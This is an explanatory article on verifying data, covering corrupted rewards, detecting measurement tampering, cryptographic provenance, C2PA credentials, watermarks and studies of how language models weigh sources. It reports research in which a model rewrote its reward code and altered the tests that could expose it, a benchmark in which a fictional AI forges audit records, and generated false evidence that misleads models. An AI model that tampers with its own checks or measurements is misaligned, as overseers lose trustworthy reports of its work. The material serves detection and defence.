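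In their mathematical model, every state of the world has a true reward, but in some states the agent observes a different, corrupted one. They proved that without assumptions about the corruption, no agent can guarantee good results. The agent could make the same observations in a world where the shower really is the best place to be. More experience does not help, because each visit to the shower produces the same high reward.

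An ordinary agent learns the reward of a state only by being in it. A robot can therefore learn the value of standing in the shower only while it is there, and the fault that makes the shower a bad place to stand also corrupts the reward the robot observes. Everitt and colleagues show that the agent can do better if it also receives feedback about states it is not in. For example, a person in the living room could tell the robot that standing in the shower is useless, or the robot could read a story in which someone considers it a bad idea.

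An agent can check a state's reward by comparing reports about it from different states. If at most q states give corrupted feedback, reports from 2q + 1 different states are enough to determine the true reward, because at least q + 1 of them are correct and agree, which makes them a majority. For one corrupted state, the agent needs three reports, the same number needed to locate one faulty sensor.

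The guarantee requires a known limit on how many states are corrupted. A fault in the robot's microphone could corrupt what it hears in every room, and a dishonest person could repeat the same false advice everywhere. More reports would not help in either case.

### When an AI system tampers with the measurements

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) studies how to detect an AI system that manipulates several measurements to make a bad result look good. For instance, a model that writes code might make the tests pass by altering them instead of fixing the program. Because a single cause can corrupt every measurement in such cases, agreement among them is weak evidence that the result is good.

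The researchers built four datasets of text, each with several yes-or-no measurements per example and a correct answer.

| Dataset | Measurements | How all of them can be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Three checks on whether a "diamond" remains in a list after a short program has run | The program removes the diamond, leaves a decoy and alters the checks |
| Generated stories | Three audits of whether a fictional AI met its profit target | The AI forges the bank's website and transaction records |
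| Text properties | Three questions about features that a certain instruction would add to a text | Other instructions add similar features |
| Function correctness | Five to ten tests of a program | The program passes the tests but fails in other cases |

Each dataset has a trusted part, with simple examples whose measurements are always right, and an untrusted part, whose measurements can be wrong. The researchers call an example a fake positive if every measurement gives "yes" but the correct answer is "no". In the untrusted training data for the diamond task, 40 percent of the examples were real positives and 10 percent were fake ones, so one unanimous "yes" in five was false. If three measurements were each wrong 10 percent of the time, independently of one another, and the correct answer was equally likely to be "yes" or "no", about one unanimous "yes" in 730 would be false.

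A detector has to tell real positives from fake ones without seeing any correct answers for the untrusted part of the data. The researchers first trained a language model to predict the measurements. They expected a model that did this well to also represent what really happened, such as whether the diamond was still there. They then tried to extract that information with probes, simple classifiers that take the model's internal numbers as input.

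One method uses disagreement between the measurements. Tampering may falsify two measurements but not the third, leaving them inconsistent. The researchers trained a probe to distinguish these inconsistent examples from trusted ones, then used it to look for tampering in examples where every measurement was positive. Another method trains a probe to distinguish trusted positives from untrusted ones, in the hope that fake positives will look less like the trusted ones than real positives do.

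The main measure was AUROC for separating real positives from fake ones. The researchers compared their methods with simple baselines, such as training only on the trusted part, and, as a ceiling, with a probe trained on the correct answers.

- On the diamond task, four methods clearly beat the baselines. The paper is inconsistent about how close they came to the ceiling.
- On the stories, the probe based on inconsistent measurements did best but was far from perfect. Some baselines did worse than guessing, because a pattern learned from the trusted stories pointed the wrong way in the untrusted ones.
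- On text properties, the same probe beat the baselines but again fell short of the ceiling.
- On function correctness, no method beat the best simple baselines. Even the model trained to predict the test results did so poorly.

Function correctness is the dataset closest to a problem software developers already have, so the failure there is discouraging. It may partly reflect the design of the data. In both the text and the function datasets, failed attempts at tampering do not leave strong evidence, which Roger and colleagues think makes the data much less realistic. They could not tell whether their methods fell short on these datasets because the methods were weak or because the data differed from real tampering. They also planted the false measurements themselves, whereas an AI system trained to avoid detection might learn to tamper with all the measurements or none, which would remove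 the inconsistent examples that the most successful probe needs.

In a later post, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) described the problem as a special case of weak-to-strong generalisation, which means training a capable model on labels from a less capable supervisor and hoping that it becomes more accurate than the labels. In tampering detection, the measurements are the unreliable labels, but each example has several, and their disagreements provide extra information.

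In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained a language model on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to exploit, then gave it access to the code that calculated its reward. In 45 of 32,768 trials, the model rewrote that code to increase its reward. In seven of those trials, it also altered the tests that could have exposed the change. The tests were not an independent source of evidence because the model could edit them too.

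## Verify where data came from and whether it was changed

Denison and colleagues found that a model that can edit its own tests can hide a failure. A developer who keeps a record of the original tests where the model can't edit it can detect the change. The same technique can show whether a photograph, a sensor log or a training set has changed since a known person or device certified it.

### Hashes, signatures and chains

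A hash function turns a file of any size into a short number. A simple one would add up the file's digits, but it would miss a change in a taxi fare from 24.00 to 42.00, because both add up to 6. A cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256 makes it practically impossible to find two files with the same result. SHA-256's output has 256 binary digits, and changing one character of the file changes about half of them. If a file's hash today equals the one someone recorded last week, the file has not changed. The hash does not show who made the file, and a person who can replace both the file and the recorded hash can hide a change.

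A digital signature closes that gap. The signer has a private key, which stays secret, and a public key, which anyone can use to check signatures. In RSA, one common method, the public key consists of two numbers, n and e, and the private key is a third number, d. To sign a hash h, the signer calculates

s = hᵈ mod n

where "mod n" means the remainder after dividing by n. Anyone can then calculate sᵉ mod n, which gives back h if the signature is genuine. Take the tiny numbers n = 33, e = 3 and d = 7. A file with a hash of 4 gets the signature 16, because 4⁷ = 16,384 leaves a remainder of 16. The check gives 16³ = 4,096, which leaves a remainder of 4 and so matches. If someone alters the file and its hash becomes 5, the old signature no longer fits. To make a new one, the forger needs d, and the known way to find it is to factor n. That is easy for 33 but far out of reach for the 617-digit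 numbers that many systems use.

A public key is useful only if the reader knows whose it is. A certificate authority therefore signs a statement, called a certificate, that links the key to a person, organisation or product. Web browsers use the same system to identify websites.

To document an edit, the editor writes a new record containing the hash of the new version, a description of the change and the hash of the previous record, then signs it. Nobody can rewrite an earlier record without breaking the link to the next one. But an editor can still leave a change out of the description, or throw away the whole chain and start a new one.

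### One photograph from camera to publication

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, publishes an open standard for such chains. C2PA calls each signed record a manifest or, less formally, a Content Credential. Suppose a photographer takes a picture of a flood and sends it to a newspaper.

1. The camera makes a manifest. In the example given by C2PA, this contains details of the camera, its location, a small copy of the picture and a hash of the image data. The camera lists these statements in a "claim", signs the claim and embeds the manifest in the image file.
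2. A time-stamp authority signs a statement that the manifest existed at a certain moment. If the camera is offline, the photographer can add the time-stamp later, provided the camera's certificate has not expired. Without one, the manifest becomes invalid when the certificate expires.
3. The newspaper's picture editor opens the file. The editing software checks the camera's manifest and records the result. The editor crops the picture and exports it, and the software signs a second manifest that names the original as its "parent", lists the crop and contains the hash of the cropped version.
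4. The newspaper's website shrinks the picture. This changes the file, so the website's software has to sign a third manifest, or the hash will no longer match.
5. A reader opens the published picture in a validator, a program that checks manifests.

The validator has four questions to settle, which correspond to the states defined in C2PA's *Content Credentials*.

| State | What the validator checks |
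|---|---|
| Well-formed manifest | The manifest follows the required format. |
| Valid manifest | The signature matches the claim, and the statements match the hashes listed in it. |
| Trusted manifest | The signer's certificate comes from an authority on C2PA's trust list. |
| Valid asset | The hash in the latest manifest matches the picture itself. |

The validator also checks that the certificate was in force at signing and that the authority had not already revoked it. According to C2PA (2025), a certificate records how well the product using it protects the signing key.

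Only the latest manifest's hash can match the published picture, because the camera's hash was computed from the uncropped original, which the reader does not have. The reader can confirm that the camera signed the earlier manifest, but has to trust that the newspaper's software checked the original and described the edit correctly. If the crop removed a rescue boat, the record shows that someone cropped the picture, but the reader would discover the boat only if the record still contained the camera's small copy of the original.

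The chain also depends on the security of every device that signs. *Content Credentials* on Kris Yotam's wiki describes a flaw in a Nikon camera's software that let people combine inauthentic images with real photographs and still get a valid signature. Nikon revoked the certificates, which warns readers but doesn't let them tell the real photographs from the composites, because the same camera signed both.

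### Watermarks

A watermark is a hidden pattern in the content itself, such as slight changes to an image's pixels or a bias in a text's word choice. A screenshot copies an image's pixels but not its metadata, so it loses the manifest but can preserve the watermark. But a watermark holds much less information than a manifest, and reading it usually requires a detector from the company that added it.

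OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) explains why the company now puts both a manifest and a watermark in its images. The manifest gives details of the image's origin, and the watermark, Google DeepMind's SynthID, can preserve a signal if the manifest is lost. PetaPixel's *OpenAI Gets Serious About Detecting Fake Images* (2026) mentions a photo competition that disqualified its winner after someone found a SynthID watermark in the picture.

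A watermark can also help a reader recover a lost manifest, by storing a reference to a copy in an online repository. A fingerprint does this without altering the picture. It is a summary that, unlike a cryptographic hash, barely changes when someone resizes or recompresses the file, so software can search a database for close matches. But different pictures can have similar fingerprints, so the search may return the wrong manifest.

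Watermarking text is harder because text has no pixels to adjust. OpenAI says its method, textGrain, changes how the model randomly chooses between words. Suppose a model is equally likely to choose "big" or "large". The system prepares two adjusted versions of these odds, 80 to 20 and 20 to 80, and a secret key determines which version the model uses at each point. The two versions average out to even odds, so the text looks normal. Someone with the key knows which word the system favoured at each point and can count how often it appears.

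A watermarked passage with 100 such choices contains about 80 favoured words. Other text contains about 50, with a standard deviation of 5, so the two are easy to tell apart. With only ten choices, a detector that requires at least nine favoured words wrongly flags about 1 percent of other passages and catches only 38 percent of watermarked ones. If there is only one right word, as in the answer to a sum, the system cannot favour an alternative and leaves no signal.

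### What survives editing and reposting

OpenAI tested textGrain in the 24 official languages of the EU. At a false alarm rate of 1 percent, the detector found the watermark in 69.0 percent of Spanish texts and 42.2 percent of Romanian texts. A stronger setting raised the detection rate in languages where it had been below 60 percent. OpenAI doesn't mention editing the texts, so the rates for paraphrased text are presumably lower.

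For images and audio, OpenAI lists ways a manifest or watermark can be lost but doesn't report how often either survives. Taking a screenshot or converting a file can remove a manifest. SynthID can withstand some cropping and screenshots, but heavy cropping, compression or added noise can make it undetectable. Substantial paraphrasing or translation can also make a text watermark undetectable.

The EU's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) lists changes that marks on AI output should withstand as far as technically feasible, including recompression, mirroring, paraphrasing, repeated translation, and printing and scanning. Companies must also assess deliberate attacks, such as removing a mark or copying it onto other content. The code sets no minimum survival rate for marks, and companies can rely on their own tests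 until recognised benchmarks exist.

Developers who rely on these marks should therefore test whether the marks remain after their own files are processed. OpenAI recommends keeping the originals and checking representative files after editing, conversion and publication. If all 300 files in a test keep their marks, the true loss rate for similar files is probably below 1 percent.

Using both a manifest and a watermark helps most if different events destroy them. Suppose a website strips the manifests from 90 percent of uploads, and the detector misses 20 percent of the watermarks. If the losses are independent, both signals are lost for 18 percent of the files. If every file with a missed watermark has also lost its manifest, the figure is 20 percent, and the manifest adds nothing to the chance of detection.

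### Lineage records for datasets

A dataset needs a longer record than a photograph because it usually combines many sources and passes through many programs. A lineage record lists, for each version of the data, its inputs, the program that produced it, that program's version and the time it ran. Suppose the taxi company learns that one batch of meters overcharged customers for three days in March. Its engineers can use lineage records to find every table and model that used those fares, instead of having to search the code or rebuild everything.

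Lineage also preserves information that cleaning removes. If a program has filled in missing distances with the average, the record shows this, and an engineer can go back to the earlier version to see which values were missing.

Several standards cover different parts of this work. PROV, from the web standards body W3C, describes provenance in terms of things, the activities that produced them and the people or programs responsible. OpenLineage defines a common format in which data pipelines report the inputs and outputs of each run. Croissant, from the industry group MLCommons, is a machine-readable format for describing machine-learning datasets. It can include a hash for each file, which a program can check. *Datasheets for Datasets*, by Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, proposed a written document that explains why people created a dataset, how they collected and cleaned it, and what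 uses suit it. Only a person can judge whether the collection method was sound.

A supplier can sign a million training images with one signature. It hashes each image, repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until one hash remains, and signs that hash. Changing any image changes the final hash, and a user can check a single image with about 20 other hashes, because 2²⁰ is just over a million. C2PA can also bind one manifest to a collection of files.

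Hashes are especially useful when a dataset is only a list of web addresses, as some large image collections are. The owner of a website can replace an image after the list's creators have inspected it. If the list includes a hash of each image, anyone who downloads the collection can reject the replacements. They will also reject images that a website has merely resized, because a harmless change alters the hash just as an attack does.

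### Origin, integrity and truth

A record may support three different claims: that a particular person or device produced the data (origin), that nobody has changed it since (integrity), and that it matches the world (truth). Digital signatures can establish origin and integrity, assuming the key is secure, but not truth.

| What happened | Valid signature? | True reading? |
|---|---|---|
| The room is at 21 degrees, and the thermometer signs a reading of 21. | Yes | Yes |
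| The room is at 12 degrees, and a thermometer stuck at 21 signs a reading of 21. | Yes | No |
| The thermometer signs a reading of 12, and someone changes it to 21. | No | No |
| The room is at 21 degrees, and a tenant correctly reports this in an unsigned email. | No | Yes |

If the leak detector in the earlier example signed its "yes", the probability that it was stuck would still be 58 percent, because the signature would only rule out forgery, which the calculation did not include. C2PA likewise explains that Content Credentials include no judgment about whether provenance information is true. The EU code describes its deepfake labels as information about artificial origin, not trustworthiness.

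Someone could photograph a fake picture on a screen with a signing camera, and the camera's signature would be genuine even though the picture is fake. A mark from an AI tool does not make a picture false, because a person may have used the tool only to remove a scratch from a real photograph. OpenAI's watermark does not show how much its tools changed.

Knowing where data came from still helps in judging whether it is true. If a picture of a flood has a trusted time-stamp from 2019, it cannot show a flood in 2026. But a time-stamp from 2026 does not prove that the picture was taken that year, because anyone can get a new time-stamp for an old picture. Two manifests that list the same parent can show that their pictures come from one original and should count as one source. A developer can also look up a signer's past accuracy, or limit what an AI agent may do with data of unknown origin.

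An AI system that uses these records needs a separate program to check them, because a language model cannot verify a signature by looking at a picture, and anyone can type "verified" into a document. That program should pass its result to the model through a channel that the document's author cannot write to, though this does not guarantee that the model will act on the result.

### What a missing record means

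Suppose 5 percent of genuine photographs and 1 percent of fake ones carry credentials that name a camera as their source. If half of all photographs are fake, finding these credentials on a photograph lowers the probability that it is fake from 50 to 17 percent.

Finding none tells the reader almost nothing. Of the fake photographs, 99 percent have no credentials, but neither do 95 percent of the genuine ones. Their absence multiplies the odds of a fake by

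0.99 / 0.95 = 1.04

and raises the probability from 50 to 51 percent. The factor grows as more genuine photographs carry credentials.

| Share of genuine photographs with credentials | Factor when credentials are missing | Probability of a fake, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.04 | 51% |
| 50% | 1.98 | 66% |
| 95% | 19.8 | 95% |

These shares refer to photographs as the reader receives them. If cameras sign 95 percent of genuine photographs but websites strip the credentials from 90 percent of uploads, only 9.5 percent of them arrive with credentials, and the factor falls from 19.8 to 1.1. Putting signing software in more cameras therefore achieves little if websites remove the credentials.

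A missing provenance record can be strong evidence of forgery when the supposed source almost always signs its data. Suppose a ministry signs 99 percent of its videos, the signatures stay attached, and forgers cannot copy them. A missing signature then multiplies the odds of forgery by 100, raising the probability from 1 percent to about 50 percent. A factory that controls all its sensors can go further and reject every unsigned reading, though it will lose some sound readings when signing fails.

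The same calculation applies to text watermarks. If 10 percent of a set of Romanian essays contain OpenAI's watermark and the detector performs as it did in OpenAI's test, a positive result raises the probability that an essay is watermarked to 82 percent, while a negative result lowers it only to 6 percent.

### Marking rules and tools in 2026

The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI systems to ensure that the output is "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". This duty has applied since 2 August 2026, but systems already on the market had until 2 December, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* page. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover.

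Independent experts published the code of practice on 10 June to help companies comply with the Act. Signing it is voluntary, and following it does not conclusively prove compliance. The code generally calls for two marks because no single technique yet meets all the Act's requirements for most content.

| Output | Marks that the code requires |
|---|---|
| Images, audio, video, and text in files such as PDFs | Signed metadata and a watermark |
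| Free-form text, such as a chatbot's answer | A watermark, because plain text cannot carry metadata |
| Free-form text of fewer than 200 tokens | None |
| Instructional output that cannot leave a closed physical product | One mark |

The code does not name a format for the signed metadata. IPTC (2026), which sets metadata standards for the press, concludes that only the C2PA format meets the code's description.

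Companies that sign the code must also offer a way to detect their marks, usually free of charge. They may restrict text detectors to verified experts, such as fact-checkers and researchers, because the results are less reliable. For now, a fact-checker may have to try each company's detector in turn, which takes time and makes a false alarm more likely. If 20 detectors each have an independent false alarm rate of 1 percent, at least one will flag an unmarked file about 18 percent of the time. The code requires companies to make their watermark detectors work together by 2 February 2027, for example through a shared service or a public mark that identifies the right detector. Such a mark would also avoid most of the extra false alarms, because the fact-checker would need to run only one detector.

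By 18 November, 266 organisations had signed the code, according to the European Commission (2026). Of these, 103 had signed the section on marking and detection, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Even if these companies comply fully, many other image generators have little incentive to mark their output, as The Next Web's *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google's SynthID* points out, and someone who wants to deceive can choose one of those.

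OpenAI opened a public verification tool in May 2026. The tool now accepts images, audio files and PDFs, and checks only for marks associated with OpenAI's own products. A positive result means an OpenAI tool probably processed the file. If the tool finds nothing, OpenAI draws no conclusion, because the marks may have been lost or the file may have come from another company's system.

The UK government is using the same technology to identify genuine content instead. Government Communications' *Content Credentials* announced a trial on 6 October 2026 in which some official content carries credentials that journalists and the public can check with free tools. A valid credential is useful evidence that a video came from the government. But the trial covers only some government content, so a missing credential is only weak evidence of forgery.

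### The privacy objection

A detailed record of origin can endanger the person who made the content. *C2PA Content Credentials and the Surveillance Risk*, by WITNESS, a human rights group that works with video, takes the perspective of journalists, filmmakers and human rights defenders. It describes seven scenarios in which hostile actors could use provenance systems to identify people, profile their behaviour or keep them under surveillance. C2PA's own example of a photograph illustrates the risk, because its manifest includes the camera's location.

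C2PA's main reply is that its standard does not require anyone making a statement to reveal their identity. This is one of two C2PA guiding principles quoted in a presentation by WITNESS, which has worked within C2PA to reduce such harms. The other is that creators must be able to remove sensitive information before sharing a file, though later users must be able to see that something was removed. These principles limit the standard, but they cannot stop an employer, a website or a government from demanding a name.

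Another reply is technical. *Privacy for C2PA signers* (Paquin, 2026) examines methods that range from signing under a pseudonym to full anonymity. In one example, a photographer who documents human rights abuses for a news agency wants to show the agency's name but not their own. The agency does not want to be able to identify the photographer, in case a government forces it to reveal who took the picture.

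WITNESS (2026) also asked for the draft EU code to limit personal data to what is strictly necessary or what the user has chosen to include. It wanted companies to be able to delete personal information from existing records if the person concerned asked or the record did not need it. The final code partly meets the first request by encouraging companies to leave out privacy-sensitive information and to store any that is necessary separately from the AI mark. It has no explicit exception for such deletions, although it allows changes to metadata for legitimate processing. OpenAI states that its marks contain no details about the user, the organisation or the prompt.

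Leaving out the photographer's name also removes evidence. A reader who knows only the news agency can check the agency's record of accuracy, but not the photographer's. If the agency can't identify the photographer either, it will find it harder to trace a series of faked pictures to one person and stop publishing them.

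## Tell a language model about its sources and test whether it listens

A program can check a document's signature, look up how often its author has been right, and give both results to a language model, but the model may not use them to weigh the document. A model can name the more reliable source and still give the same answer whichever claim that source supports, so asking it which source is more reliable doesn't show whether it uses the information.

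### Swapping two track records

Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, tested 13 language models on 500 invented scenarios. One of them concerns reference binder LO-0001, which is in either the upper or the lower cabinet:

- A trusted record gives the binder's location at 10:00.
- Observer 1 later reports that it is in the upper cabinet. Seven of this observer's eight earlier reports were correct.
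- Observer 2 reports that it is in the lower cabinet. Four of this observer's eight earlier reports were correct.
- The evidence from both observers shows only part of the binder's label.

The researchers asked which observer had the better record and, in a separate conversation, which cabinet the evidence supported for 14:00. They then exchanged the two track records, left everything else alone and asked again. The effect of the swap is

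P(Observer 2's claim given that Observer 2 has the better record) − P(Observer 2's claim given that Observer 1 has the better record)

where each probability is the share of scenarios in which the model chose that claim. Suppose a model chooses Observer 2's claim in 90 of 300 scenarios before the swap and in 210 after it. The share rises from 30 to 70 percent, an effect of 40 percentage points. A model that always follows the better record scores 100 points, and one that ignores the records scores 0.

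The table shows results for the 300 most tightly controlled scenarios.

| Model | Names the better source | Effect of the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0 points |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.2% | 0.7 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73 points |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 points |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 points |

All seven models almost always identified the better source, but they differed in how much this affected their choices. Qwen3.8-27B did not change its choice in any scenario, while GPT-6 Sol changed its choice in every one. An ordinary accuracy test would not have shown this difference. When Zhang and colleagues added a trusted record of the location at 14:00, all seven models gave the right answer at least 96 percent of the time.

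A small effect can be reasonable. The earlier formula for a source's expected reliability gives 80 percent for seven correct reports out of eight and 50 percent for four out of eight. If both cabinets were equally likely beforehand, Observer 1's claim would be 80 percent probable before the swap and 20 percent probable after it, so a careful reader would change their answer. But a reader who was more than 80 percent sure that the binder had stayed where the 10:00 record put it could reasonably choose that cabinet both times. Zhang and colleagues therefore count neither answer as correct and measure only the change.

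A model can also name the better source without accurately tracking how often each source has been right. When both observers had been right seven times out of eight, Qwen3.5-27B never identified their records as equal, and GPT-5.4 did so only 4 percent of the time. In a separate test, Qwen3.5-27B ranked unequal records correctly in 99 percent of cases but recalled both exact counts in only 55 percent.

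### Copied reports and the order of documents

Zhang and colleagues also varied how many reports a model received and where they came from. They started with one messenger who passed on one original record. Then the same messenger repeated the report, and next a second messenger passed on the same record. Finally, the second messenger passed on a separate record, which is the only step that adds evidence. Each of the first three columns below gives the change from the previous step, in percentage points.

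| Model | Same messenger repeats the report | Second messenger copies it | Second messenger has a separate record | Reports placed before the 10:00 record instead of after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 2 | 6 | 59 | −44 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | −7 | 8 | 20 | −8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3 | 1 | 75 | −14 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17 | 10 | 27 | −2 |
| GPT-6 Sol | −23 | −1 | 42 | 0 |

A separate record had the largest effect on all five models, so none of them treated copies as equal to new evidence. GPT-5.4 came closest to ignoring copies. Simple repetition still moved Claude Opus 4.7 by 17 points, and GPT-6 Sol by 23 points in the opposite direction.

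These figures can change with the test scenarios. In another set of scenarios, which varied track records, evidence quality and independence together, separate records moved GPT-6 Sol by less than one point instead of 42. A developer therefore cannot assume that a model that discounts copies in one kind of document will do so in another.

The last column of the table shows the effect of reordering the same text. Every report included a time, so the order should not have mattered. When the reports came first, Qwen3.5-27B chose the reported location 44 points less often, which means it favoured whatever came last. InternVL3.5-14B showed the opposite pattern, choosing the reported location 39 points more often when the reports came first.

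An average can hide part of this effect. GPT-5.4's 14 points are the average of 2 points for reports about 08:00 and 26 points for reports about noon. The time of the event should matter, because a report can override the 10:00 record only if it describes a later event. Moving the reported event from 08:00 to noon changed GPT-6 Sol's choices by almost 100 points but Claude Opus 4.7's by only 25.

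### Restating the facts and adding a rule

To see whether a different presentation could make models use the track records, the researchers added text just before the final question. They tried four additions, none containing new evidence, on three Qwen models in all 500 scenarios. The table shows the effect of swapping the track records, in percentage points.

| Added text | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen3.6-27B |
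|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | 1.0 | 4.6 |
| Irrelevant text of similar length | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| The relevant facts in prose | 0.2 | 25.6 | 13.6 |
| The same facts arranged by source | 0.2 | 25.2 | 17.8 |
| The arranged facts plus a rule for weighing them | 0.6 | 64.4 | 65.0 |

Under the rule, the model had to consider each source's history, the quality and independence of the evidence, and when the events happened. It was also not to count copies as extra support or decide by the order of the text. With this rule, the effect of the swap rose to about 65 points in the two larger models. Arranging the facts by source made little difference to the effect.

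Restating the same facts changed the two larger models' choices, which suggests that they had not simply weighed the track records and found them unimportant. The smaller model did not respond to the track records under any condition, although the rule made it more sensitive to whether reports had separate origins.

Irrelevant text also changed the effect of document order, reducing it from 42 to 16 points in Qwen3.5-27B but raising it from 17 to 35 in Qwen3.5-9B. A developer who adds source information and sees an improvement should therefore check whether any text of the same length would have helped as much.

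Zhang and colleagues did not try the rule on Qwen3.8-27B, the model that did not respond to the swap. In a separate test, they gave it each source's exact number of correct reports just before the question, and the effect was still zero. The scenarios are also short and artificial, so the effects may differ in a long conversation or with real documents.

### Judging a source by what it is

Most documents do not come with a record of eight verified reports. Their labels may show only that one comes from a government agency and another from a stranger on social media. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, studied how 13 open-weight models respond to such labels. They gave each model two tables that conflicted on one detail of an invented person, building or event, such as someone's nationality, and measured how much the probability of each answer changed when they attributed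 the tables to invented sources.

Eleven of the 13 models favoured government agencies and newspapers over named individuals and social media users. All of them tended to favour newspapers with a larger circulation and social media users with more followers. But repeating a claim from a less credible source could reverse these preferences. Additional training reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79 percent while keeping at least 73 percent of the original preferences.

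Schuster and colleagues also asked the models directly which source was more credible. In 139 of 195 comparisons, the model stated the same preference that its behaviour showed, but more strongly. In 38, the model significantly preferred one source when asked and the other when it had to choose between their claims. This gap differs from the one that Zhang and colleagues found, but both mean that developers need to measure the models' answers directly.

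Yao, Zhang and Bi (2026), in *AuthorityBench*, tested how well five models judge authority in the first place. They used three datasets:

- The first contains 10,000 web domains, each with a PageRank score, which is high when other high-scoring pages link to a site.
- The second contains 22,000 basketball players, films and songs, scored by how many language editions of Wikipedia cover them.
- The third contains 120 yes-or-no questions on topics such as medicine and current affairs, each with ten web documents from sites with high and low PageRank scores.

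The researchers compared each model's ranking with the scores using a rank correlation, which is 1 when the two orders match and 0 when they are unrelated. Qwen3-32B had the highest correlation for web domains, at 0.75. It reached 0.86 for basketball players but only about 0.5 for songs.

Showing the model text from each website often made its judgment worse. The correlation was 0.74 when Qwen3-32B scored a list of domains by name alone and 0.63 when it also had text from the pages. The researchers suggest that the text draws attention to style instead of authority. But the text helped with pairs of sites that had nearly equal scores. When Qwen3-32B scored each site separately, it ranked 73 percent of these pairs correctly with text and 36 percent without it.

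Yao and colleagues then used these judgments to filter documents. A model scored the sources of the ten documents from their web addresses alone, and a program passed only the highest-scoring document to the model that answered the question. The table compares this filter with using all ten documents and with using only the most relevant one.

| Model | All ten documents | Most relevant document | Most authoritative source |
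|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 53% correct | 48% | 67% |
| Qwen3-14B | 58% | 52% | 77% |
| Qwen3-32B | 55% | 63% | 70% |
| Llama-3-8B | 51% | 38% | 64% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 58% | 43% | 63% |

Random guessing would score 50 percent, so the models did little better than chance when given all ten documents. Filtering by authority helped every model, although the size of the gains is uncertain with only 120 questions. The method avoids the problem that Zhang and colleagues found, because the model that writes the answer never has to weigh the weaker sources.

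The filter can also discard the only correct document. PageRank measures a site's prominence, and a specialist's blog may be more reliable on its subject than a large news site that attracts more links. Yao and colleagues acknowledge this and add that even some official websites score low because few pages link to them. A developer with records of which sources have been right should prefer those records to a general measure of prominence.

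### Polished false evidence

A document can look credible because someone wrote it to look that way. For Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Facade of Truth*, a language model turned real news articles into 4,800 false claims on eight topics and then produced evidence for them in three steps:

1. A planner drafted evidence, such as an invented expert statement or leaked report.
2. A reviewer looked for conflicts with well-known facts.
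3. A refiner rewrote the evidence to remove those conflicts but keep the misleading conclusion. The review and rewriting could then continue for further rounds.

Seven models rated their belief in each claim from 1 (strongly disbelieve) to 5 (strongly believe). The table shows two of the models' average ratings for the subtlest third of the claims.

| What the model received | GPT-5 | Qwen-turbo |
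|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 1.94 | 2.03 |
| The claim and the first draft of the evidence | 1.72 | 2.15 |
| The claim and evidence after one round of rewriting | 3.57 | 3.71 |
| The claim and evidence after three rounds | 3.91 | 4.05 |
| The same evidence with a warning from GPT-4.1 | 2.81 | 2.71 |

The first drafts had little effect and made GPT-5 slightly more sceptical. After one round of rewriting, both models were more inclined to believe the claims than to reject them. Wan and colleagues report an average increase of 93 percent across the models, but this percentage depends on the scale starting at 1. GPT-5's increase from 1.94 to 3.91 is 102 percent, but would be 210 percent on a scale from 0 to 4. The increase of about two points out of a possible four is easier to interpret.

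The false evidence also affected the models' advice. Adding it to 800 questions, such as whether the user needed a vaccination, changed 29 percent of GPT-5's recommendations and 38 percent of Qwen2.5-72B's, often from cautious to riskier.

More reasoning did not protect the models. Qwen-turbo rated the false claims 23 percent higher with its reasoning mode on than with it off. Wan and colleagues think reasoning models give too much weight to whether the evidence is internally consistent. Human experts judged 89.5 percent of the evidence credible, so a model with only these documents to go on could hardly have known they were false.

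The proposed defence is a second model that reads the evidence first and adds a warning about its apparent intent. Warnings from GPT-4.1, which had also written the evidence, lowered belief in the claims by an average of 32 percent. Warnings from Qwen2.5-72B lowered it by 11 percent. All 4,800 claims were false, so the tests cannot show whether such warnings also lower belief in true reports.

### Memory against context

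Early research on conflicting information mostly studied conflicts between the facts a language model memorises during training and the text in its context, which is the material supplied with a question. For example, a model may have memorised the name of one prime minister when a document names another, and it has to choose which to use. It needs to accept some corrections from documents to stay up to date, but if it accepted all of them, anyone could plant a false answer.

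Schuster and colleagues summarise earlier studies, which found that features unrelated to a source's reliability affect such choices. Models tend to favour documents that agree with their memory, closely match the question, repeat what other documents state or were written by a language model. These tendencies can help when most documents are sound, but someone can exploit them by publishing many copies of a false claim.

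*ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) deals with disagreements among the documents themselves. It splits a model's answer into separate claims and compares each claim with every document. It counts a claim as conflicted if at least one document supports it and another contradicts it. A claim that acknowledges both sides counts as supported, so a balanced answer should have few conflicted claims.

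The researchers gave three models sets of documents that disagreed and asked for 100 short reports. Detailed instructions to mention disagreements reduced the share of conflicted claims in GPT-5.4-Mini's reports only from 51.3 to 50.2 percent, and raised it from 53.9 to 55.8 percent in Qwen3-32B's. The measure may be part of the problem, because if a report describes each side in its own sentence, the method can count both sentences as conflicted even though the report as a whole is balanced.

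Pointing out specific conflicts worked better than general instructions. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that often attract false answers, Liu and colleagues told each model which of its claims conflicted with the retrieved documents and asked it to answer again. This raised Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's accuracy from 84.9 to 89.0 percent, while a general instruction to consider the evidence resulted in 86.8 percent. Among the questions with detected conflicts, the model corrected 37 of 50 wrong answers and changed 5 of 171 right answers to wrong ones. GPT-4.1-mini gained only one percentage point.

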